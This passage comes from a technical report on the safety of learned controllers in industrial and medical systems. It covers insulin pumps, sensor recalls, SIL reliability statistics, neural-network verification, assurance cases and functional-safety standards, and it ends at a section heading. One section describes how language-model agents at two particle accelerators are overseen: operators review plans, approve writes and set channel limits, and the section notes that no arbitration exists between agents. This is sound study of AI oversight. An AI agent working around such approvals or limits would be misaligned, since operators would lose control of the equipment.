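DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% at the start to around 30% after about nine months. It had kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites. Those figures also come from the developers, and they suggest that savings depend heavily on the building.

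### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An automated system connects a glucose monitor, a dosing controller and an insulin pump. The monitor is a kind of soft sensor. A filament under the skin produces a current that depends on the glucose in the fluid between the cells, and software converts the current into an estimate of blood glucose. Glucose in that fluid lags blood glucose by several minutes.

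Control-IQ, an insulin pump controller from the US company Tandem, predicts the patient's glucose half an hour ahead every five minutes. It then controls the pump by applying fixed thresholds to that prediction. The thresholds for its ordinary daytime mode are listed below, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

| Predicted glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background supply of insulin |
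| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the patient's programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Increases it, and can add a correction dose up to once an hour |

A falsely high glucose reading can lead to an insulin overdose. Injected insulin cannot be removed and keeps working for hours, and very low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Too little insulin, the result of a falsely low reading, usually does harm more slowly, but a patient who goes without insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Stopping the pump is therefore safe only temporarily. When readings are missing for too long, Control-IQ returns to the programmed rate, as an ordinary pump would deliver.

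#### What the monitor has to achieve

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the monitor and the controller as separate devices, so a controller can work with monitors from other makers. The rule for integrated monitors, 21 CFR 862.1355, requires a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the readings must meet these limits.

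| Reading (mg/dL) | Share close to the blood value | Share not far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole measuring range, over 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. Each percentage is a lower 95% confidence bound, so the observed share must be somewhat higher.

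These limits allow large errors. A reading of 100 is within 15% of the blood value if that value is between 87 and 118, and within 40% if it is between 71 and 167. The dose needs little or no change across the first range, but a patient may need quite different treatment at the ends of the second.

The rule also forbids the most dangerous errors. In the study, no reading below 70 mg/dL may coincide with a blood value above 180, and no reading above 180 may coincide with a blood value below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. A controller that predicts glucose levels is sensitive to this error, because extending the false rise over 30 minutes would make its prediction at least 90 mg/dL too high.

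Grouping the results by reading, instead of by true value, suits a controller because the controller receives only the reading. It also exposes false lows. Suppose 4% of all readings are genuine lows and another 0.1% are false lows, each wrong by more than 40 mg/dL. False lows then make up 2.4% of readings below 70 mg/dL, so the monitor fails the 98% requirement.

The limits are still averages over many patients and sensors. With one reading every five minutes, a 1% error rate could mean that every sensor gives about three bad readings a day, or that one sensor in a hundred is always wrong. A controller can smooth over three scattered bad readings a day, but smoothing doesn't help when the sensor is always wrong.

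#### What the controller has to do

Under 21 CFR 862.1356, the maker of an insulin controller must specify how well a glucose monitor has to perform before it may supply readings, and how well a pump has to perform before it may accept commands. The maker also needs a way to ensure that connected devices meet those specifications. The rule limits the monitor's errors in advance and leaves the controller's maker to allow for those that remain. It does not require the monitor to send an error estimate with each reading.

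The rule requires treatment to stay safe both when communication between the devices fails and when it resumes. The Airbus A330 in the Qantas accident dived because of a weakness in this kind of change, from held data back to live data. Tests must also show that the system handles and records events that happen while communication is down, such as a blocked pump or a command that never arrives. The rule also requires clinical data on the controller, a hazard analysis, and a plan that sets out which company investigates when something goes wrong with devices from several makers.

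This interface specification is much fuller than anything published for the distillation column or the data centres. Its weakest point is that the controller gets glucose readings only from the monitor, so a plausible but wrong reading passes every communication check.

#### What the trials found

Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ on 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The 112 people with automatic dosing spent 71% of their time with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, up from 61% before the trial. The others, who used a monitor and a pump without automatic dosing, stayed at 59%. One person in the automatic group developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar.

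A glucose monitor measured the time in range, and in the automatic group the same monitor drove the pump. An inaccurate monitor could therefore have made the result look better than it was. Blood tests provided a separate check. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, was 0.33 percentage points lower in the automatic group. By 2025 the American Diabetes Association's standards of care recommended automated delivery as the preferred way to give insulin in type 1 diabetes.

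### Abbott's falsely low readings

On 24 November 2025 the medical device company Abbott announced a correction covering about three million glucose sensors in the United States. Some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors from one production line could give falsely low readings over an extended period. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events possibly linked to the fault, 57 of them in the United States. It also reported seven deaths, none in the United States.

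A falsely low reading can lead a patient to make harmful decisions. Someone whose glucose is 200 but whose phone shows 65 may eat sugar and may skip or delay an insulin dose. Abbott's announcement gave similar examples. The patient may still catch the error, because the reading may not match how they feel and they can check it with a fingerstick blood test.

Automatic dosing adds a second way for the same error to cause harm. The Libre 3 Plus can supply readings to some automated pumps. If the readings stay near 65, a controller with thresholds like Control-IQ's will hold back insulin for as long as it predicts a low, and the patient's true glucose will keep rising. This requires no human decision and can happen while the patient is asleep. The false reading may also set off a low-glucose alarm, and if the patient responds by eating, glucose will rise faster.

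Abbott's announced totals are evidence that falsely low readings are dangerous, but they do not show how many of the injured people used automated pumps, so they do not establish how much of the harm, if any, automatic dosing caused. They also do not give a reliable injury rate, because patients and doctors do not report every case and a report does not prove that the sensor was the cause.

The fault also shows the limit of a clinical study, which measures the errors of only the sensors tested in it. If a production line later makes sensors with different errors, the study's percentages don't apply to them. The FDA rule therefore also requires controls during manufacturing and before release. A finger-prick test protects the patient even if those controls fail, because it uses a different instrument, but people have fewer reasons to do one when the system is automated.

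### Language-model agents at two particle accelerators

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) presents software from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that lets a language model carry out written requests on large equipment. The model first writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of every step, and an operator can edit or reject it before anything runs. Analysis runs in a read-only mode, while code that changes the machine runs in a separate mode that requires human approval.

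The laboratory installed the system in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam usually stops work at all of them for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised trial on the running machine. An operator asked the system to move a set of magnets through their range and back, and measure how the beam's width changed.

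The system found the relevant control channels and looked up the range of the magnets' movements over the previous three days. It then wrote a script that stepped through 30 positions in each direction, waiting five seconds and taking five measurements at each. The experiment worked, and the beam behaved the same in both directions, as the physicists expected. Hellert and colleagues, who developed the system, estimate that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, but the estimate covers only one task and does not come from a timed comparison.

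The site requires an operator to approve every kind of write access. Approving a script is harder than approving a single setpoint, because one decision can cover about 60 movements of a magnet. Fixed checks in Osprey can take over part of that work. A facility can list the channels that the software may change and set a permitted range for each, so a command outside the range fails even if the operator missed it.

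A second accelerator, the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory, also uses Osprey. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of its uses there are read-only. In one, the agent triggered a set of fast measurements to trace an unwanted 60-hertz movement of the beam, and found one magnet power supply that stood out from the rest. Engineers have scheduled it for inspection, so a wrong answer would mean an unnecessary inspection.

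When the agent at Argonne does move equipment, it mostly starts routines that people have already tested. To measure beam quality in the injector, which feeds the main ring, it chooses the configuration and runs an existing scan, but does not write the logic that moves the magnets. This division of work is sensible because the language model's uncertainty affects which tested routine runs and with what settings, but not each movement.

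The platform limits each channel to a range, but a combination of permitted values can still be harmful, just as an inlet valve kept within a fixed range can still overflow a tank. The platform also does not arbitrate between agents working on the same part of the machine, so together they could cause a fault. Du and colleagues say the lack of arbitration has not been a practical problem while write access is so restricted, but that it will have to be added explicitly as the number of agents grows.

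### Results from simulations and recordings

Some of the more ambitious proposals have not yet controlled a real plant. Mansouri, Reuthe and colleagues (2026), in *AAOSC*, describe software agents that supervise a simulated factory for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. The agents monitor the process for faults such as a stuck actuator or a biased sensor, diagnose them by a weighted vote, then override the conventional controller's flow rates and setpoints. The work comes from the Technical University of Denmark and the company SiC Systems, on whose board Mansouri sits.

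This is the reverse of a gate with a trusted fallback. The system is meant to return to a safe baseline policy if communication fails, but that does not help when the agents communicate well and agree on a wrong diagnosis. They trained on faults from the same simulator, so a fault missing from it could mislead many of them at once.

Mansouri and colleagues report that the agents significantly shortened the disturbances compared with the conventional controller alone, but give no figure. They call the result a proof of concept, not evidence that the system is ready for industry.

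A related test of fault detection, also in simulation, is difficult to interpret. The detectors reportedly caught more than half the faults without any false alarms, which would require an AUC above 0.5, yet their AUC was only 0.41 to 0.43. The paper says its scoring is inverted, which could explain the low number. But a lower AUC would then be better, and the simpler version of the detector, at 0.35, would have beaten the paper's preferred version.

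Small models on cheap chips are closer to practical use, though the evidence is still indirect. Scaramuzza and Tamburri's classifier for the cable-burying machine is a logistic regression, a simple formula with readable weights. They used it to test the beliefs of experienced operators. The data supported the belief that pushing the cable deeper raises the risk of a peak, but not the belief that driving faster does. Adding the operators' knowledge to the model roughly halved its false alarms.

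Scaramuzza and Tamburri estimate that following the model's advice on speed would cut unproductive time by 11%. They replayed the advice against recordings of past work but did not try it on the seabed, and a recording cannot show how the machine would have behaved at a different speed. They also point out that crews tend to speed up when conditions are easy, which may be why the recordings show no link between speed and force peaks. A controller that sped up at other times could cause the peaks it was meant to avoid.

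## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

A learned controller has run the distillation column in Yokkaichi for more than four years. Even if it caused no dangerous failure in that time and nobody changed it, four years of operation would show only, at 95% confidence, that dangerous failures happen less than once every 16 months on average. Safety standards require a much lower rate.

### The SIL bands

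IEC 61508 sets two scales for its safety integrity levels. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, such as the tank's trip, the standard limits the probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a function that is needed more often or works continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table also shows how much failure-free evidence would support the upper limit of each band at 95% confidence.

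| SIL | PFD | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 |

The National Academies contrast these targets with image recognition, where an error rate of 5% on a standard benchmark counts as excellent. They consider it essentially impossible for statistical learning alone to close the gap between that and a failure rate below 10⁻⁹. But the two figures measure different things. A model that classifies one image a second with a 5% error rate makes about 180 mistakes an hour, but how many of them cause a dangerous failure depends on the rest of the system.

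### Counting demands without a failure

Suppose a trip fails on a fraction p of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. The probability that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers can claim a PFD below p at 95% confidence if a trip that failed at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

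For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.1, so the claim needs 299 demands. For p = 0.001 it needs 2,995. The number of demands needed is approximately 3/p.

If a function in continuous use fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). This probability falls to about 5% when T is 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ takes at least 3/λ failure-free hours. For a rate of one in a million hours, that is about 3 million hours, or some 340 years on one unit.

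A trip needs a true PFD well below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing the test. A trip with a true PFD of 0.005, half the limit, gets through 299 demands without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a PFD of about 0.00017. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 demands instead of 299.

To establish a SIL for a float switch and a valve, engineers combine failure rates recorded on many similar parts with regular tests of the installed ones. Plants rarely wait for demands instead, because if the tank's normal control fails once in ten years, its trip would take almost 3,000 years to face 299 demands. The recorded rates are useful because such parts tend to break in the same few ways everywhere. A learned model fails on inputs that it handles badly rather than by wearing out, and a table of component failure rates contains no information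 about those inputs.

Engineers can pool evidence by running the same model on 342 tanks for a year instead of one tank for 342 years. But if all the tanks hold the same liquid in the same climate, a condition that would make the model fail may not occur in any of them.

### Why representative demands are scarce

The rule applies only if the demands are sampled from the same mix of conditions that the trip will face in service. Suppose the trip uses a camera model that fails whenever there is foam, and one overfill in 200 involves foam. The trip's PFD across all overfills is 0.005, which meets a limit of 0.01, but on a tank whose liquid always foams, the trip would fail at every overfill.

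An engineer also cannot count five minutes of one-second estimates from a single overfill as 299 demands. The estimates share the same foam, light and camera, so they count as one demand. Staged tests are easier to arrange, since operators could fill the tank to 90% with water once a day and have 299 tests in ten months. But a real overfill usually starts with another fault, such as a stuck valve or an unexpected liquid, which a staged test leaves out. This omission matters less for a float switch, because fewer things affect a float than affect an image.

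Test data can also share a flaw with the training data. The National Academies describe a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. It would score well on any test set in which the bears also stood in snow. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data, and that testers alter backgrounds to expose such shortcuts.

They also want accuracy targets for each operating scenario, so that good results in common conditions can't hide bad ones in rare conditions. This requires more testing. If engineers divide the tank's demands into 20 scenarios and want a PFD below 0.01 in each, they need 5,980 demands in total. Simulation can produce that many, but then someone has to show that the simulator reproduces the real tank's foam, glare and faults. Some assumptions can't be checked in advance. For instance, an estimate of how well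 a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs holds only if the unfamiliar inputs used in testing resemble those that appear later.

### Why retraining can void earlier evidence

The National Academies conclude that systems in changing environments need to keep collecting new cases and retraining on them. Retraining may change a model's output for any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. If version 1 of a tank model has met 2,995 demands without a failure, the count for version 2 restarts at zero unless engineers can show that retraining could not have affected those results.

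Recordings can recover some of the evidence. A trip doesn't influence the tank before it acts, so engineers can run version 2 on the recorded inputs from earlier demands and check whether it would have tripped in time. This doesn't work for a model that controls the inlet, because the new version would have moved the valve differently and changed the later readings. Engineers also can't use demands from the retraining data as test data.

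Retraining and testing a model until one version passes weakens the evidence further. If ten successive versions each have a PFD of 0.01, and each gets 299 fresh demands, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A gate where a rejected model can be retested has the same weakness. The team should therefore report the failed versions along with the successful one.

A model retrained every month would need to run on about 4,100 units to collect 3 million hours before the next version replaced it. Few plants can do that. It is more practical to freeze the model for long periods, or to base the reliability claim on a gate and a trip that stay the same when the model changes.

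### When layers share a fault

Layers of protection spread the burden of proof, since no single layer has to be extremely reliable. For the tank without an operator, multiplying 0.1 control failures a year by a trip PFD of 0.01 gave an accident rate of 0.001 a year. That is valid only if the trip is just as likely to work after a control failure as at any other time. Suppose the control loop and the trip read the same model, and 10% of control failures come from an error that also disables the trip. Those failures always cause an accident, and the trip still stops 99% of the rest:

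0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year.

That is about 11 times the first figure. Cutting the trip's PFD to 0.001 reduces the accident rate only to 0.0101, because the shared error causes almost all the remaining accidents. Keeping the original trip but cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% reduces the rate to about 0.002.

Testing can't easily show that the shared fraction is this small. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that fewer than 1% of control failures disable the trip requires 299 control failures in which the trip still worked. One tank would take almost 3,000 years to produce that many. The argument for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, for example from a float switch that shares no sensor, software, power supply or maintenance procedure with the model.

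### Voting among models

A plant could train three models and trip when at least two of them report a high level. If each misses 5% of high levels, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. But models trained on similar data have gaps in the same places and learn the same labelling errors. Suppose 2% of high levels come with a kind of foam that is missing from the training data and defeats all three. To keep each model's total error at 5%, let each miss a further 3.1% of the other high levels independently. The vote then fails about 2.3% of the time, three times as often as the first calculation predicted. With five models and a majority of three, the figure falls only to 2.03%. More models bring it closer to 2% but never below.

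Using a different network design for each model may remove some shared errors, but it doesn't add the missing images. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more. If one model misses 5% of high levels and a float switch has a PFD of 0.01, a trip that shuts the inlet when either detects a high level fails on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of demands, provided the two fail independently. A false alarm from either one also shuts the inlet, so the model's false alarms still have to be rare.

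When several models vote, engineers should measure the vote's reliability by counting the test demands on which the whole vote failed. Multiplying the models' separate error rates assumes that the models fail independently, which is in doubt. Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they can make the same error. The designers of the Airbus A330, for example, knew that two sensors on the same side of the aircraft could be wrong together.

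### Proofs about small networks

For some networks, a proof can cover more cases than any test. Take a very small one that sets the tank's inlet:

opening = max(0, 9 − 0.1 × level).

At a level of 84%, the controller opens the inlet to 0.6, or 60%. For levels from 90 to 100, the expression 9 − 0.1 × level lies between −1 and 0, so the opening is 0. This calculation covers every level in that range, including those between test points.

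Verification software passes ranges through a larger network in the same way, layer by layer. The ranges can become too wide to be useful, because a simple calculation ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. The tool β-CROWN splits the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter bounds for each. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites this tool and others, including work that verified learned controllers together with a model of the plant, in one case for emergency braking. It reports that the methods can handle realistic networks of the sizes used in control and perception. The National Academies say that methods for certifying resistance to small image changes don't scale to large, deep networks. Both statements can be true, because many controllers have only a few inputs and need only a small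 network.

Camera models are hard to verify both because they are large and because nobody has a mathematical description of every image that a tank at 95% might produce. An engineer can, however, write down the set of levels from 90 to 100. As with a PLC program, a proof about the tiny inlet network doesn't establish that the level it receives is correct.

### TaxiNet

Another approach is to measure how often a vision model makes each kind of mistake, without analysing its internals, and then calculate how those mistakes affect the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller with fixed rules steers left, right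 or straight.

Their analysis has four steps.

1. Divide the plane's state into five positions across the taxiway and three headings.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers, and record how often it gives each estimate for each true state.
3. Replace the camera and TaxiNet with this table of probabilities, and connect it to the controller's rules and a simple model of how the plane moves.
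4. Use software called a probabilistic model checker to add up the probabilities of all the sequences in which the plane moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

TaxiNet put the plane in the correct position category for 62% of the images and in the correct heading category for 70%. Those figures alone don't determine how dangerous the errors are. When the plane is on the centre line but pointing right, TaxiNet gets the heading wrong 48% of the time, but many of those errors lead the controller to go straight or to turn left anyway. The published table and control rules imply a 9.5% chance that the plane turns further right in the next step, which counts as a failure. For a plane pointing left, the chance of the corresponding mistake is 0.6%.

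The table is least reliable where mistakes matter most. TaxiNet was correct on 84% of 4,084 images taken near the centre line, but on only 25% of 398 images from the far left. It never placed the plane on the right in those 398 images, so the analysis gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the zero-failure rule, 398 images without the mistake support only a probability below about 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the results, but they could not calculate them beyond four steps within a two-hour limit, and they left out mistakes that never appeared in the data.

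The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and their distribution stays the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters. They split TaxiNet's images by lighting and found that it estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They also calculated the chance that the plane strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures below are worst cases, assuming at least a 90% probability that the plane starts centred and straight.

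| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half, because it treats the lighting as changing at random at every step, when in a real evening it stays dark. Even the 3% is much too high for a safety function, so these results are mainly useful for showing engineers where the system needs work. In a simulated race car, the same method gave a worst-case failure probability of 34% on a track of four left turns and 7% on one of four right turns.

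Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose each stretch has a failure probability of at most ε whenever the plane starts in an acceptable state, and each stretch that doesn't fail leaves it in an acceptable state. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.03, the bound for ten stretches is about 26%. The rule covers any mixture of the listed lighting conditions, but a specialist has to write the list and may leave out a condition such as rain at night.

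Later work addresses other weak points. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each measured probability with a cautious bound based on the number of samples, and tests the method on simulated emergency braking. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

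An engineer could build a similar table for a camera that watches the tank, but the most important rows, those above 90%, would be the hardest to fill.

### The assurance case

Tests, proofs and closed-loop calculations each support only part of a safety claim. An assurance case is a written argument that connects them. It breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and others published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for learned components. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument. The table applies the stages to a camera model that trips the tank.

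| Stage | What it might contain for the tank |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The hazard of an overflow, and a requirement to order the inlet shut before the true level reaches 99.5% |
| Requirements for the model | Recognise levels of 90% and above, with a PFD below 0.01 |
| Data | Images from the same type of camera, with levels checked by dipstick and enough examples of high levels, foam and darkness |
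| Learning | The trained model, a record of design choices and the developers' own test results |
| Verification | At least 299 representative demands that the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Tests with the real PLC and valve, and a log of errors found in service |

If a later stage fails, engineers go back to an earlier one. For example, if a log shows that the model missed foam, they might change the data requirements, retrain the model and repeat the verification. A reviewer can also use the chain to trace a test back to the hazard that made it necessary.

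*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. Such a controller creates its own data as it acts, so the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of fixed data sets. The developers don't see the verification plan. The requirements apply mainly to sequences of actions, because a single action often can't be called safe or unsafe by itself.

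Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. It appeared to meet all three requirements in the general tests. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of them and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so the team recommended returning to the data stage. The separate verification plan was worthwhile because the developers' random trials had not exposed the problem.

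The passing results were weaker than they looked. The developers recorded a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials, which at 95% confidence supports a claim of only about 57.6%. The 20-step limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but they compared it with the average time, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions above 20. The printed formulas for the model checker also seem to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so that, read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. Running the check would expose an error that large but might not expose a subtler one, so an assurance case also needs reviewers who compare each test with the requirement it is meant to support.

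### Assurance material from foundation models

Writing requirements, test scenarios, proofs and the rules for runtime monitors takes a great deal of skilled work. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed using foundation models, large general-purpose models that include language models, to draft them. An independent tool checks each draft wherever correctness has a formal definition. If the tool finds a counterexample, the foundation model revises the draft and resubmits it. Trust rests on the checker, so an unreliable foundation model does not make an accepted proof invalid.

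Two systems already generate tests for self-driving cars from written documents. TARGET translates traffic rules into a small formal language and then into simulated tests. SAFE builds test scenarios from accident reports. Engineers could use the Buncefield report in the same way to design a plant test in which the level gauge freezes and the inflow then rises.

In the tank example, the proposal works best where a requirement is already precise. Suppose a foundation model drafts the rule "if the level is 90 or above, the inlet command is closed". A model checker can prove that the PLC program obeys it. But if "level" refers to the estimate in the PLC's memory, the proof succeeds even when the estimate is 15 points too low and the tank is overflowing. Zheng and colleagues warn that a formula can be valid in form but misrepresent the requirement it came from. They call for human review, consistency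 checks and test evidence. Human review is harder to do well when the drafts are fluent and nearly always right, as it is for an operator who approves a model's setpoints all day.

If one foundation model drafts both a requirement and its tests, a single misunderstanding can make the requirement wrong and also let it pass the tests. Having people write the tests from the original hazard analysis would reduce this risk.

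Generated tests don't solve the problem of sample size either. A foundation model can produce 299 overfill scenarios in an afternoon, but it doesn't sample them at the rates they occur in the plant. Engineers therefore can't claim a PFD below 0.01 even if the trip passes all 299, though a failure in any realistic scenario still reveals a fault.

For systems that change, Zheng and colleagues suggest giving each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. When engineers replace a component, they would repeat only the checks that the change affects. On the tank, this could mean they don't have to prove the PLC program again each time they retrain the model. But if the model's contract guarantees a PFD below 0.001, the new version must still handle 2,995 representative demands without a failure. The proposal is a research agenda, and it lists combining proofs, test statistics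 and field records into one system-level claim as an unsolved problem.

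## What standards, regulators and laws require

Evidence that a learned model is reliable takes a long time to collect, and retraining can invalidate that evidence. Rules for industrial plants therefore tend to limit what a model may do, however reliable it has been. Most allow a model to advise operators, and many allow it to control a process within limits. The rules differ on whether it may also protect the plant.

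### Separating protection from control

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both require engineers to keep protection separate from normal control.

IEC 61508 lets a plant leave its ordinary control system outside the safety rules if that system is separate from the safety systems and independent of them. Engineers must also identify the dangerous ways it could foreseeably fail, and they may not claim that such failures happen less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The rate assumed earlier for the tank's normal control, one failure in ten years, is close to this limit.

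So even if a learned level controller could run for a century without a dangerous failure, the trip's designers would have to plan for one about every 11 years, unless they developed the controller itself as a safety system. A bad controller can still invalidate their calculation. If it overfilled the tank every month, the trip would face over a hundred times as many demands as they had planned for. By the zero-failure rule, it takes 34 failure-free years on one tank to show that a controller meets even the permitted rate of about one dangerous failure every 11 years.

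IEC 61511 has a similar rule for process plants. It also says that if a device's failure would both upset normal control and disable the trip that should respond, engineers may share that device between the two only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. An example is a single level estimate that both controls the inlet and decides when to trip. Based on the figures in the previous section, few such designs would pass.

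The standard also lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection inside the ordinary control system, unless they build that protection to the safety standard. This limit applies to a gate that runs in the same PLC as the level loop, even if a mathematical proof supports the gate.

Separating protection from control doesn't by itself keep learned models out of protection, because a trip with its own camera, computer and neural network could be fully separate from the level loop. Whether such a trip is acceptable depends on what the standards require of its software.

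### What the 2010 edition says about AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, barely mentions AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, note that its tables of software techniques mark AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. They say this is because AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure.

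That goes further than the entry does. Its title restricts it to fault correction, meaning software that uses AI to recover from faults, so it doesn't address a neural network that reads a tank's level from a camera image. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because engineers may use the technique if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees.

It would still be hard to make such a network comply. The standard calls for engineers to write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. A trained network's behaviour comes from its training data, and no line of code corresponds to "recognise a level above 90%". The 2010 edition therefore offers no practical way to qualify the camera trip, although it does not prohibit it.

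### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, was a first attempt to fill this gap. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

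TR 5469 classifies each application by usage level, which describes how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. The last column below shows how the levels apply to the tank.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A model that decides when to trip |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the trip's sensor and reports them |
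| B1 and B2 | Only in the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system | A language model that drafts the trip's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that controls the level |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | An adviser with read-only access to plant data |

The level controller belongs at C even if the trip is completely separate, because a worse controller makes the trip act more often. The adviser stays at D only while nobody relies on it for protection. If the safety calculation counts an operator's response to alarms as protection, and the adviser influences that response, the adviser moves up to C.

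The technology class describes how well engineers can justify the AI itself. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. In class II they are not, but engineers can identify further methods that would show the necessary properties. In class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

The class depends on the application as well as the technique, so the tank's models can only be classified provisionally. A logistic regression with a few readable weights could plausibly be class I. A frozen camera network might be class II if engineers can define its operating conditions and test it within them. A language model used to trigger the trip would probably be class III. The trip is at usage level A1 whichever model it uses, but its chance of approval depends heavily on the model.

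### The standards in preparation

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the specification covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and engineers are to apply it together with existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

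The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, opened a draft of the edition's general requirements for comment under the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to class I software and, together with the extra requirements of TS 22440, to class II software. It mentions class III only in a note that integrity levels can apply to the hardware running such software.

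If that wording is kept, camera-based trips will have a recognised way to qualify for the first time, though trips based on a language model still won't. But the route for class II depends on TS 22440, so the new edition will be of limited use for learned models until that specification is finished.

The third edition is at a late stage. IEC's entry under the same title shows that on 29 May 2026 Part 2, on hardware, reached the stage for receiving or registering the final text. The schedule for the European version of IEC's 2025 draft gave 7 September 2026 as the publication date for Part 1, but The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The later date looks more realistic because the final text of Part 2 still needed a vote after May.

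### The December 2025 guidance

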